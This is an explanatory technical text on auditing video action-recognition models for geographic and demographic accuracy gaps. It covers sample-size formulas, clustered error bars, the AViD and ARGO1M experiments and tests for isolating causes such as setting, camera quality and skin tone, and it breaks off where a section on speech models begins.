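A model trained on few clips from Africa may still work well there, because many actions look similar everywhere. Testing this requires a disaggregated evaluation, which measures accuracy separately for each region, because an overall average can hide a complete failure in one of them. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 items from one group and 10 from another. A model that gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong has an accuracy of 90%.

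### Designing the test

Exploratory evaluations look for gaps, while confirmatory ones test a hypothesis stated in advance. A hospital in Nairobi might want to confirm that a fall detector is less accurate on its wards than in the vendor's test. Confirming a gap takes more care than exploring, because any other difference between the two sets of video, such as lighting or camera height, could create a gap or hide one. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

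Every region's clips should cover the same action classes, and the model's labels must include all of them. Accuracy can also differ between regions just because the mix of classes does. Suppose that in each of two regions, a model correctly labels 90% of clips of an easy action and 50% of clips of a hard one. If easy clips make up 80% of the first region's test set and 40% of the second's, the model scores 82% and 66%, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the mix. An auditor can avoid this by calculating accuracy separately for each class and then averaging over the classes.

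Restricting the test to shared classes leaves out local actions that the model has no label for and will always get wrong. The auditor should count those separately. If a model correctly classifies 60% of local clips that show a listed action, but one local clip in five shows an action missing from the list, its accuracy on all local clips is 48%.

The test clips should come from a different source than the training clips. Kinetics-700-2020 has its own 67,858 test clips, according to Smaira and colleagues. If their origins match those of the whole dataset, about 600 have an African upload location, which is less than one per class. The test clips also went through the same title search, image classifiers and vote as the training clips. If that process rejected a local way of performing an action, it is missing from the test too, and the model loses no points for failing to recognise it.

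Footage from the place where the model will be used is the best match, though a hospital would need patients' consent to use it. Video from local websites is cheaper, but the people who upload it may not be typical. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that when test data are a biased selection, results by group may be invalid unless evaluators state their assumptions about how the data were selected. If mostly well-off families in a country post videos of their kitchens, a test on those videos is a poor measure of how well the model recognizes cooking in poorer homes.

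Local annotators should label the clips, preferably without seeing a model's suggestions. Labelling errors limit measured accuracy. If annotators mislabel 2% of clips from one region and 10% from another, a perfect model would score 98% and 90%. Having two people label each clip independently, and reporting how often they agree in each region, gives some warning of uneven labelling errors.

Other differences between the regions' clips can also affect the results. Barocas and colleagues cite a test of face recognition by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the systems missed more matches between photographs of Asian people than of Black or white people. NIST notes in its report that the time between the paired photographs differed by group, which may have caused the gap. An auditor can hold such a factor constant, for instance by using only well-lit clips, but the test will then miss any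 gap that appears only in poor light. Testing a range of lighting conditions in every region is more informative but requires more clips.

The test should also cover the whole system. A fall detector may have to find a person in the picture before it can classify the movement. If the auditor tests it only on clips where it has already found someone, the results will leave out every patient it failed to detect.

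### How many clips each region needs

Testing too few clips can make a real gap look like chance. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number needed. It requires two choices. The significance level, usually 5%, is the risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. With those values, and with p₁ and p₂ as the true accuracies in two regions and p̄ as their average, the number of clips per region is

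n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For accuracies of 70% and 65%, p̄ is 0.675. The first term in the square brackets comes to 1.298 and the second to 0.557. Their sum squared is 3.442, and dividing by 0.05² gives 1,377. An auditor therefore needs about 1,400 independent clips from each region. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Accuracy in the better region | Accuracy in the worse region | Clips needed per region |
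|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 8,400 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,400 |
| 70% | 60% | 360 |
| 70% | 55% | 160 |

Local clips are usually scarce, but extra clips from the other region can partly make up for that. With ten North American clips for every African one, about 780 African clips are enough to tell 70% from 65%. However many North American clips are added, the test still needs about 700 African ones.

A confidence interval gives the range of gaps reasonably consistent with the results, so it is more useful than a statement that a gap is or isn't significant. If a model scores 70% on 150 clips from one region and 65% on 150 clips from another, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −5.6 to 15.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap is not significant, but a vendor who reported only "no significant difference" would leave out that the model could be 15 points worse in the second region.

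The usual formula for such intervals is unreliable when there are very few clips. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an old alternative for proportions, gives 84% to 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that calculates it. The software was written for language models, but it only needs a table showing which items each model got right, so it would work for video clips too.

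Comparing many regions raises the risk of false alarms. Six regions make 15 pairs, so at a significance level of 5% an auditor would expect 0.75 false alarms even if the model were equally accurate everywhere. Holm's method, which Chandrahas's software also includes, reduces this risk by setting stricter thresholds. The most significant of the 15 gaps must pass at 0.05/15, the next at 0.05/14, and so on until one fails. Chandrahas applied the method to a published ranking of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. An auditor who cares about one country can avoid most of the problem by choosing that comparison in advance.

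### Several clips from one uploader

The figure of 1,400 assumes that the clips are independent. Ten clips from one uploader probably share a kitchen, a camera and a cook, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. The usual adjustment is to multiply the required number of clips by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of clips per uploader and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the results are within one uploader's clips. An ICC of 0 means that they are no more alike than clips from different people, and 1 means that they are all right or all wrong together. In studies of teaching, where the clusters are classes or hospital departments, the ICC is typically between 0.01 and 0.10, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. Clips from one kitchen may well be more alike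 than students in one class, so an auditor should estimate the ICC from a small pilot.

With an ICC of 0.3, chosen here only for illustration, the requirement changes as follows:

| Clips per uploader | Design effect | Clips needed per region | Uploaders needed per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,377 | 1,377 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2,616 | 654 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5,095 | 510 |

At this ICC, a test needs at least about 413 uploaders per region to reach 80% power, however many clips each uploader provides. Money is therefore usually better spent on finding more uploaders than on cutting more clips from the same videos.

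The confidence interval needs the same adjustment after the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for language models. The standard error measures how much a result would vary from one sample to another. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model gets clip i right and 0 if it gets it wrong, s̄ the average over all n clips, and SE the ordinary standard error. The clustered standard error is then

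√[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different clips from the same uploader. If the results within uploaders are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary standard error was right. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

The standard error of the accuracy gap between two regions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 1,400 independent clips per region and accuracies of 70% and 65%, the 95% interval for the gap is 1.5 to 8.5 points. If the clips come in groups of four with an ICC of 0.3, the interval widens to between 0.2 and 9.8 points, and the gap is barely significant.

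*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that the adjustment is appropriate when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about people who are not in the test. Auditors nearly always want to do that here, since the model's future users will be different people from the uploaders. With few clips or few uploaders, even clustered intervals can be too narrow. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

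A buyer choosing between two models needs fewer clips if both are tested on the same ones. The same clips tend to be hard for different models, and Miller recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each clip. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and similar variances, this halves the number of clips needed.

### The AViD experiment

Piergiovanni and Ryoo's 2020 paper on AViD appears to contain the first direct test of how a video dataset's geography affects accuracy. They used a 3D ResNet-50, a neural network that processes multiple video frames together, so it can learn from movement as well as appearance. They trained one version on Kinetics-400 and another on AViD, then tested both on AViD clips from each region, using only the 397 classes the two datasets share.

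| Training set | Accuracy on North American clips | Accuracy on African clips | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 72.8% | 58.4% | 14.4 points |
| AViD | 75.2% | 71.4% | 3.8 points |

The Kinetics model was wrong on about 27% of the North American clips and 42% of the African ones. Training on AViD raised accuracy slightly on the North American clips and by 13 points on the African ones.

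A 14.4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. By the formula above, about 170 independent clips per region would be enough to detect it with 80% power. Roughly one in 15 AViD videos has an African location, so even a random test set of 3,000 clips would contain about 200 African clips.

Restricting the test to shared classes makes it easier than real use and excludes every action that Kinetics-400 lacks. On AViD's full list of classes, the same type of network gets only 48.2%, according to Piergiovanni and Ryoo's project page.

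### Does the experiment show that geography matters?

In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer recommended rejection. The reviewer pointed out that the same action can have different or even opposite meanings in different cultures, as nodding does, and that the paper did not examine how often this happened in AViD or how it affected accuracy. The reviewer also found it unclear whether models trained on AViD did better because of its range of countries, its size or its video quality. Only one table dealt with country diversity, which was supposed to be the paper's main contribution. The reviewer also worried that researchers might call their models fair just because they had trained them on AViD, which is itself unbalanced.

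After reading the response from Piergiovanni and Ryoo, the reviewer raised the paper's score from 4 to 5 but still opposed acceptance. The area chair, who made the recommendation to the conference, called the concerns "legitimate" but accepted the paper as an important step towards datasets designed for people of any culture.

The objection about size and quality is the most important for an auditor. AViD has about 410,000 training clips, while Kinetics-400 has 246,245. The test clips also came from AViD's own pipeline, so the AViD model had trained on clips with the same kinds of source, face blurring and annotator habits. Any of these could raise its accuracy even if geography had no effect.

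Most of them, however, should also help on North American clips, so AViD's 2.4-point advantage there is a rough estimate of the effect of size, quality and familiarity. Subtracting it from the 13.0-point advantage on African clips leaves 10.6 points. The difference between the two accuracy gaps (14.4 minus 3.8) is also 10.6 points.

Low scores are easier to raise than high ones, which might account for some of the remaining 10.6 points. Comparing the share of errors eliminated is fairer in that respect, and the difference is still large. Training on AViD eliminated about 9% of the errors on North American clips and 31% on African clips.

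Size alone probably would not have done this either. Smaira and colleagues trained one network on increasing numbers of Kinetics clips. Going from 100 to 200 clips per class raised accuracy from 38.8% to 48.6%, but going from 500 to 600 raised it only from 55.7% to 58.1%. Kinetics-400 already has more than 600 training clips per class, so a larger version with the same mix of countries might have gained a couple of points. Anyone repeating the experiment could use Kinetics-600 as the baseline, as Piergiovanni and Ryoo also did, because its 392,622 training clips nearly match AViD's total.

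The subtraction doesn't remove advantages that are specific to African clips. If those clips came from different websites than the North American ones, the AViD model could have learned the look of those sites. It would have a similar advantage if a few prolific African uploaders had clips in both the training and test sets. Keeping all of an uploader's clips in the same set rules out this second advantage.

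The labels may instead have hidden part of the gap, because AViD's annotators saw suggestions from a Kinetics-trained model. If that model mistook a local form of an action for something else and an annotator accepted the suggestion, the clip was mislabeled, and a Kinetics-trained model that made the same mistake in testing would be scored as correct. If the annotator chose "other", a difficult clip was removed from the comparison. If either happened more often with African video, the Kinetics model's true accuracy there is below 58.4%. The size of this effect is unknown. To measure it, local annotators would have to relabel a sample of the clips without seeing the suggestions.

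In their final version, Piergiovanni and Ryoo added an experiment, presumably in response to the reviewer, that trained models on AViD clips from one region and tested them on clips from the others. A single pipeline produced all of the clips, so this design avoids the differences between Kinetics and AViD. The useful comparison is between models tested on the same clips. In an invented example, a model trained on African video scores 60% on African clips and 55% on North American ones, while a model trained on North American video scores 50% and 65%. Each model beats the other by ten points on clips from its own region. Harder clips in one region can't explain this pattern, because both models are tested on the same clips.

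Such a comparison is only fair if the training sets are the same size. AViD's training set has roughly 100,000 North American clips and 27,000 African ones, going by the geotag shares given earlier, so a model trained on all of the African clips would have about a quarter as much data as one trained on all of the North American clips. Cutting every region's set to the size of the smallest fixes this but produces weaker models.

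The AViD experiment is good evidence that the origin of training video affects accuracy, at least for this network and these classes. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect, and it doesn't show what about the African clips caused the errors. The cause could be the way people move, the objects around them or the quality of the recording.

### One model with two averages

A global average depends on how much weight each region gets. If aᵣ is the accuracy in region r and wᵣ is that region's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the weighted average is Σ wᵣaᵣ. The table shows this calculation for the Kinetics-400 model. One column weights regions by their share of the dataset's videos, based on upload location, and the other by their share of world population. Both leave out Oceania, and each entry is the number of percentage points a region contributes to the average.

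| Region | Weighted by Kinetics-400's own mix | Weighted by world population |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 44.6 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 0.5 | 11.0 |
| Europe, Latin America and Asia | about 26 | about 49 |
| Weighted average | about 71% | about 63% |

Both columns use the same model and the same regional results, but their averages differ by about eight points. The average is higher when the test set has the same skew as the training set. If accuracy on African clips fell from 58.4% to zero, that higher average would drop by only half a point, which few people would notice.

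Weighting by world population isn't always right. A company with 80% of its customers in Brazil and 20% in Portugal should weight by those proportions and test in both countries. For the hospital in Nairobi, even the African figure of 58.4% is only a rough guide, because it combines countries as different as Egypt and South Africa.

Reweighting can also make the average less precise. Asia has about 59% of the weight in the population column. If the test included only 200 independent Asian clips, and accuracy on them was around 65%, the uncertainty in the Asian result would move the world average by up to 3.9 points in either direction. An auditor who plans to report a population-weighted average should therefore collect the most clips from the most populous regions and publish the regional results alongside the average.

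### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the AViD comparison with a video model from 2025 or 2026. The 14.4-point gap was measured on a network that was already ordinary in 2020, and it may be larger or smaller in current models, which learn from far more video. The ARGO1M dataset tests action recognition in new locations using first-person video, and the newer *Ego4OOD* (2026) tests models on first-person video that differs from their training data.

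Other recent work suggests that the problem persists. *EgoGroups* (2026) tests whether models can identify which people in first-person street video form a group. Accuracy varied considerably between regions, and the better results came largely from regions with Western cultural influence. When the models named activities, "moving goods" was prominent in Africa and "riding a motorcycle" in Asia. The paper notes that these labels could reflect either what people were doing or stereotypes in the models. In question answering, *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) reports that the best model's accuracy fell to 28% for Telugu, a language of southern India.

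In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) tested models trained on Kinetics-400 on computer-generated clips that differed only in the actor's skin tone. In one example, a model correctly labelled a light-skinned figure as "cartwheeling", but labelled a dark-skinned figure making the same movement as "capoeira", the Afro-Brazilian martial art. Since nothing else had changed, the model must have used skin tone as a clue to the action. The experiment tested only the effect of appearance, so a model that passed it could still fail to recognise actions in unfamiliar kitchens, or unfamiliar greetings.

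Repeating the AViD test with a current model looks feasible. Piergiovanni and Ryoo's project page has the labels and the videos to download, though a regional comparison would also need the clips' locations. Many current models have been trained on huge amounts of web video, which may include some of AViD's clips, so the test would be more convincing with local video that no model has been trained on.

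## Finding out what causes an accuracy gap

A model's accuracy can differ between countries for many reasons. Piergiovanni and Ryoo's Kinetics-trained network scored 14.4 points lower on African clips than on North American ones. The two sets of clips may have differed in their settings, the objects and tools people used, how people performed the actions and what they looked like. Household income, camera quality and the accuracy of the labels may have differed too. An auditor needs to know which of these differences caused the gap, because they need different remedies. For example, collecting more local video does little to fix wrong labels.

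These differences usually occur together. A clip from a poorer home may show an unfamiliar stove, filmed in dim light on a cheap phone. To separate them, an auditor changes one factor, keeps everything else the same, and compares the model's answers on each pair of clips. Suppose the auditor replaces the background in 200 clips. The model gets 30 clips right only with the original background and 10 right only with the new one, so it gets 20 fewer right overall and its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. If the counts were 20 and 20, the model would have changed its answer on at least 40 clips, but its accuracy would be the same.

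The effects of separate factors may not add up to the whole gap. In another invented example, a model's accuracy falls by 3 points when the kitchen is unfamiliar and by 2 when the video is blurry, but by 12 when both are true. If only the kitchen is unfamiliar, the model can still use the frying pan as a clue, and if only the video is blurry, it can use the kitchen. With both problems, it has neither clue. Factors that are likely to occur together therefore need to be tested together as well as separately.

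### Missing an object or misnaming it

The easiest way to start is to sort the errors a model has already made, because this needs no new video. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* for models trained on Cityscapes, a set of 3,475 images taken from cars in Germany and neighbouring countries. The method also suits video, though these models worked on still images and their training images were purpose-made rather than drawn from films or YouTube.

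The test used 10,547 street images from six continents. A model had to outline each vehicle or person and name it. The score for each object, from 0 to 1, is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together. A model that outlines a bus perfectly but calls it a car scores 0 for that bus, the same as if it had missed it.

To tell these errors apart, Nair and colleagues merged classes that look alike and scored the same predictions again. Cars, buses and trucks became one class, motorcycles and bicycles another, and pedestrians and riders a third. If a model had outlined a bus with a score of 0.6 but called it a car, the bus now scored 0.6 instead of 0. The table gives the results for one of their six models, a version of OneFormer. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

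| Class | Score in Europe | Score in Africa | Gap before merging | Gap after merging | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 92% |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 29% |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0% |

The model found African buses almost as well as European ones but often labeled them as cars. Many buses in Africa are minibuses, which look like European vans or large cars. Many motorcycles in Africa and Asia have thin wheels, and the model often labeled them as bicycles.

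Nair and colleagues conclude that misnaming is the main source of geographic bias in these models. That is clearly right for buses, but in the comparison between Africa and Europe, misnaming accounts for less than half of the gap for motorcycles, riders and trucks. Most of the rest presumably comes from objects that the model missed or outlined badly. The African results also come from only 154 images, which contain 80 buses. Another model, Faster R-CNN, did not have the same problem with buses and scored slightly higher in Africa than in Europe even before merging.

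Some of the misnaming may come from the labels. If European annotators would have called a minibus a car, the model learned their rule correctly, but the test labels follow a different one. Having both groups of annotators label the same pictures would show whether their rules differ.

Merging classes also works for actions. Kay and colleagues list the Kinetics classes that one of their models confused most, including "sweeping floor" with "mopping floor" (27%) and "cooking sausages" with "cooking chicken" (29%). An auditor can merge such pairs and recalculate the accuracy in each region. Accuracy will rise in every region because there are fewer ways to be wrong, so the useful result is the change in the gap. If the gap nearly closes, the model recognises the general kind of action across regions, and broader classes may be good enough for the buyer's purpose.

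Some answers marked wrong are correct. A Kinetics clip of someone texting while driving shows two actions from the dataset's list but usually has only one label, so a model that names the other action is scored as making an error. Kay and colleagues therefore prefer to count an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. If clips from one country more often show two actions at once, part of the gap will disappear under this measure.

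### Setting, objects and camera

Models can recognise many actions with little use of movement. Kay and colleagues trained one network on still frames and another only on the motion between frames. The still-frame network was somewhat more accurate overall, at 56.0% against 49.5%, but the difference varied widely between classes. The motion network was 5.3 times as accurate as the still-frame network on "rock scissors paper", but its accuracy on "making a sandwich" and "eating cake" was a tiny fraction of the still-frame network's. Kitchens and food look different around the world, so unfamiliar settings and objects should reduce accuracy most in cooking and eating classes. An accuracy gap concentrated in those classes suggests that differences in appearance are the cause, while a gap in classes that depend on motion suggests differences in how people move.

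Swapping the backgrounds of clips directly tests whether the setting affects a model's answer. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes tests on clips that show a person performing one action against a background taken from a different action. Every type of model sometimes named the action associated with the background, though video-language models did so less than the rest. The problem was worst for distinctive backgrounds that nearly always appear with the same action.

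To apply this to countries, an auditor could put people filmed in Lagos into kitchens filmed in Chicago, and the reverse. Cutting people out and pasting them elsewhere leaves visible traces that may themselves lower accuracy, so the auditor should also move some people between two kitchens in the same city. If accuracy falls by 4 points after the move within a city and by 9 after the move to Chicago, about 5 of the 9 points come from the setting.

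Clothes and tools are harder to separate from the person. *ALBAR* (2025), a training method meant to reduce such shortcuts, uses a pair of tests for this. The first puts a moving person in front of an unrelated background, and the second freezes the picture. A model that still names the action in the frozen version must be using something other than movement, such as the person's clothes, pose or equipment. The strictest score counts a clip as correct only if the model is right on the moving version and wrong on the frozen one. In one case, a baseball uniform probably misled an ordinary model.

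Camera distance also affects accuracy. Băltărețu and colleagues rendered the same movements from about one metre away, showing a figure from the waist up, and from about six metres, showing the whole body. Models recognised cartwheels, jogging and yoga better from far away, and drinking and crying better from close up. People in small rooms have to film from closer, so differences in home size could explain part of an accuracy gap between countries.

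If one country's clips are typically blurrier and more compressed than another's, an auditor can test whether recording quality contributes to the accuracy gap. The auditor reduces the better clips to the same resolution, frame rate and compression as the worse ones, then tests the model again. If the gap falls from 14 points to 10, recording quality accounts for roughly 4 points of it. The auditor can test for framing in the same way, by cropping the wider shots.

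Measuring the effect of income requires comparing homes within the same country, because a different mix of richer and poorer homes can create a gap between countries, just as a different mix of classes can. Suppose a model scores 75% in well-off homes and 60% in poorer ones in every country. If well-off homes supply 80% of one country's clips and only 20% of another's, the model scores 72% in the first country and 63% in the second. Nair and colleagues summarise earlier studies of still photographs, which found lower accuracy in poorer countries for household goods such as soap and spices. Uploaders rarely state their income, so an auditor may have to rely on visible signs, such as the type of stove or floor, or ask the people who made the clips.

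### Leaving out a country and adding it back

All of these tests change the clips a model is tested on. Researchers can also change the training data and see which addition closes the gap. Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues (2023) built the ARGO1M dataset for this purpose in *What can a cook in Italy teach a mechanic in India?* It has 1,050,371 clips of 60 actions in 10 scenarios, such as cooking, gardening and shopping, and 13 locations (eight countries outside the United States and five American states). The clips come from Ego4D, 3,670 hours of video that volunteers recorded with head-worn cameras. This video is purpose-made, like Cityscapes, but it shows everyday life.

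The actions are simple verbs such as "take", "cut" and "wash", and they look different depending on what people are doing and where. For example, a cook cuts with a knife and a builder with pliers. A cook in Japan may cut seaweed sheets with scissors, and a mechanic in India cuts metal with an angle grinder.

For each of ten tests, Plizzari and colleagues chose one scenario in one location, such as shopping in India. They then removed all clips of that scenario and all clips from that location from the training set. A standard model trained on the remaining clips averaged 21.8% accuracy over the ten tests, and their own training method reached only 25.2%, compared with 10.8% for random guessing.

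Next, they added clips back. One version of the training set regained shopping clips from other countries, another regained Indian clips of other activities, and a third included Indian shopping itself. If a₀ is the accuracy with neither factor in the training set, a₁ the accuracy when the training set includes the tested combination, and aₓ the accuracy after adding back only factor x, then the share of the loss that x recovers is

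(aₓ − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀).

With invented accuracies of 20%, 30% and 24%, for instance, the share is 4/10, or 40%.

For shopping in India, adding back Indian clips of other activities improved accuracy, but adding back shopping clips from other countries did not. For arts and crafts in Italy, arts and crafts clips from elsewhere recovered 40% of the loss, while Italian clips of other activities recovered none. For a model meant for Indian shops, Indian video of almost any activity would therefore be more useful than shopping video from other countries. For one meant for Italian craft workshops, craft video from anywhere would be more useful than Italian video of other activities. In general, accuracy rose when the training set included clips that matched either the location or the activity, and rose further when it included clips that matched both.

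The ten results also give little sign that places outside the United States are harder than places within it. Average accuracy was 21.8% in both the four tests on American states and the six tests on other countries, and random guessing would have scored about 11% in both groups. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but a model trained without data from Pennsylvania was about as inaccurate there as other models were in countries missing from their training data.

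Clips from one location in this experiment have many things in common. Indian clips share shops, goods, clothes and street noise, but they may also share cameras and annotators. Annotators can affect the results because the action labels come from their written descriptions of the clips. Plizzari and colleagues noticed that annotators often used "put" and "drop" interchangeably, and suspected this was because some were not native English speakers. The model answered "put" for about 16% of the "drop" clips and "drop" for about 10% of the "put" clips. If annotators in one country had their own habits of word choice, a model trained on clips from that country could learn those habits and score higher there without recognising actions any better. Merging "put" and "drop" before scoring would remove this effect for those two words.

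Adding clips back also makes the training set larger, which is another complication. Removing an equal number of clips from other places would keep the size constant. Plizzari and colleagues also trained only a small network on top of features from a model pre-trained on Kinetics. If those features left out some detail of an Indian shop, adding Indian clips could not restore it. Retraining the whole model might show a larger benefit from local video.

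The method also cannot fully separate scenarios from locations, because some activities were filmed mostly in a few places. Much of the video of people playing games, for example, is from Britain, Minnesota and Indiana. Plizzari and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which is why they tested the two kinds of shift in pairs.

### Changing only a person's skin tone

No two real performances of an action are identical, so Băltărețu and colleagues used computer-generated video to isolate skin tone. They applied movements from a motion-capture library to realistic digital bodies. They used ten movements for each of 20 actions and rendered each movement with every combination of seven skin textures, two camera positions and three backgrounds, producing 8,400 clips. The textures are labelled by ethnicity, such as "African", "Hispanic" and "white", rather than ordered from light to dark.

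The background strongly affected the models' answers. With an autumn park behind the figure, for example, they tended to choose from a few answers, such as golf, whatever the figure was doing. Băltărețu and colleagues therefore compared skin tones using only the camera position and background that worked best for each action. This left 200 movements, each in seven versions that differed only in the figure's skin.

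The researchers started with five models trained on Kinetics-400 and dropped two that did very badly on the synthetic clips. Even in the best settings, the other three, SlowFast, MViT and TC-CLIP (which also uses text), reached only 10%, 12% and 38% accuracy, according to *Are we SMPLy biased?* (Băltărețu, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper.

For every pair of skin textures, Băltărețu and colleagues calculated how often each model gave different answers to the same movement. All three models changed some of their answers. TC-CLIP was the most accurate model, but it had the highest rate of changed answers for every pair. The paper shows these rates only in a chart, without exact numbers.

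The dataset may explain why the model's prediction changed from "cartwheeling" to "capoeira" when the figure's skin was darker. Both are Kinetics-400 classes, with 616 and 1,092 clips, and cartwheels are common in capoeira. If dark-skinned people appear more often in the capoeira clips, the model could have learned to use skin tone to choose between the two. An auditor could check this by counting how often dark-skinned people appear in a few hundred clips from each class. A second example, in which darker skin changed the prediction from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball", is harder to explain this way.

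Some of the changes in the model's answers may have little to do with skin. A model that gets only 10% of the clips right probably scores several answers about equally on many of them, so any small change in the picture could switch it from one wrong answer to another. Rendering the same figures in a different shirt would show how often that happens. If a new shirt changed 15% of the answers and a new skin texture changed 16%, skin tone would have almost no effect beyond that of changing the shirt. Băltărețu and colleagues report no such comparison.

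The models initially appeared to change their answers significantly more often for some pairs of skin tones than for others, but nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A model that changed its answers equally often for every pair would produce the same result, so this is not evidence that the models ignored skin tone.

An early experiment in the thesis shows the risk of mistaking one factor for another. Băltărețu trained a small network to tell whether animated cubes were bouncing or orbiting. All of the training cubes were red or blue, and accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when some of the test cubes were green. The drop looked like colour bias, but accuracy improved considerably when Băltărețu restricted the range of camera angles, which suggested that the network's main weakness was with viewpoint. Each test set had only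 five videos, so the percentages are rough.

More realistic pictures would make the skin-tone test more convincing. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes one way to make them, by editing the face in a real photograph and leaving the clothes, pose and background alone. In a typical edited photo, the face changed about eight times as much as the rest of the picture. The method covers only still images. In video, the edited face would have to stay consistent from frame to frame, because flicker could itself affect the answers.

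### Why other tests find small differences

Two other checks found little difference between groups of people. In 2017, Kay and colleagues tested their model on the rarer gender in classes that were mostly men or mostly women, such as "dunking basketball" and "cheerleading". The model correctly classified every clip with a woman in "playing poker" and "hammer throw", where most of the people were men. They suggest the model could rely on the objects and movements instead of the person's appearance.

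Kay and colleagues don't say how many of the poker clips showed women. Each class has 100 test clips, so if there were ten, a perfect score on those ten would be compatible with a true accuracy from 72% to 100%. One of their exceptions also shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. The model recognised adults wrestling in a ring better than children wrestling at home. Without clips of children wrestling in a ring, the researchers could not tell whether the age or the setting was responsible.

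A second, more recent check, *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026), tested four models that handle text, images, sound and video: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. The video came from Casual Conversations v2, in which 5,567 paid or volunteer participants in seven countries answer questions or read aloud from a novel. The models chose from six descriptions, such as standing, sitting, walking and waving. Their overall accuracy ranged from 62% to 84%, and the standard deviation across age, gender and skin-tone groups never exceeded 2.3 points. Gemini was slightly more accurate for people with the darkest skin (85.1%) than the lightest (80.7%).

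Between 66% and 88% of the models' answers were "standing". A model that always answered "standing" would be equally accurate for all groups in which people stand equally often, so similar scores don't prove that a model recognises everyone's movements equally well. The samples were also small. Elobaid reports 20 clips per group, but a score such as 85.1% is impossible with exactly 20 clips, so some groups must have had more. Even with 100 clips per group and accuracies around 80%, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 11 percentage points.

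These findings are compatible with the cartwheel example. Elobaid's models had six broad categories, none obviously associated with an ethnic group. A Kinetics model has 400, including pairs such as cartwheeling and capoeira that look alike but may show different groups of people. The footage also differed. Casual Conversations shows real people filmed with ordinary cameras, whereas the rendered figures were unlike anything in Kinetics, which made the models' predictions less certain and easier to change.

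The studies also measured different things. Băltărețu and colleagues counted changed answers, while Elobaid compared accuracy. If a model gets 20 of 200 movements right with one skin texture and a different 20 right with another, at least 40 of its answers have changed but its accuracy is the same. This would matter to a hospital even without an accuracy gap, because the model would miss different falls for different patients.

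None of the three studies compares countries either. Elobaid doesn't break down the video results by country, although the participants came from seven. A model could be equally accurate for every skin tone in similar rooms and still do badly in kitchens unlike those in its training data. Small differences between demographic groups therefore don't contradict the gap that Piergiovanni and Ryoo found between Africa and North America. Settings, objects, people and cameras could all differ between videos from the two continents.

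### Matching symptoms to causes

The table lists the tests in rough order of the resources they need, from least to most. A gap may have several causes, so the other tests are still worth running after one test explains part of it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses similar classes, such as sweeping and mopping, more often in one country | Classes that are too narrow, or different labelling rules | Merge the classes and recalculate the gap |
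| Local annotators often disagree with the existing labels | Wrong labels | Have local annotators relabel a sample without seeing the model's answers, then score it again |
| Errors cluster in dark, blurry or tightly framed clips | Camera quality or position | Degrade or crop the other country's clips to match |
| Accuracy differs as much between rich and poor homes as between countries | Income | Compare homes with similar incomes in both countries |
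| The gap is largest in cooking, eating and other classes that depend on appearance | Unfamiliar settings or objects | Swap backgrounds between countries, and within one country as a control; then swap the objects |
| The gap is largest in classes that depend on movement | A different way of performing the action | Film people from both countries performing both versions in the same room |
| Errors are more common for people with a certain appearance, even in similar scenes | Use of skin tone, gender or age as a clue | Change only the person's appearance, and compare the effect with that of a new shirt |
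| None of the other tests explains the gap | Several local differences acting together | Retrain with local clips of other activities, then with foreign clips of the same activity, keeping the training set the same size |

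## Speech, face and deepfake-detection models

Developers also use online video to train models that recognise voices, transcribe speech and detect faked faces. Most of this video is interviews, talks and celebrity clips, and the people in it come from a similarly narrow set of countries. Evaluations need to count different types of error separately. For example, a bank's voice check can reject a customer or accept a thief, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each happens.

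### Recognising a speaker's voice

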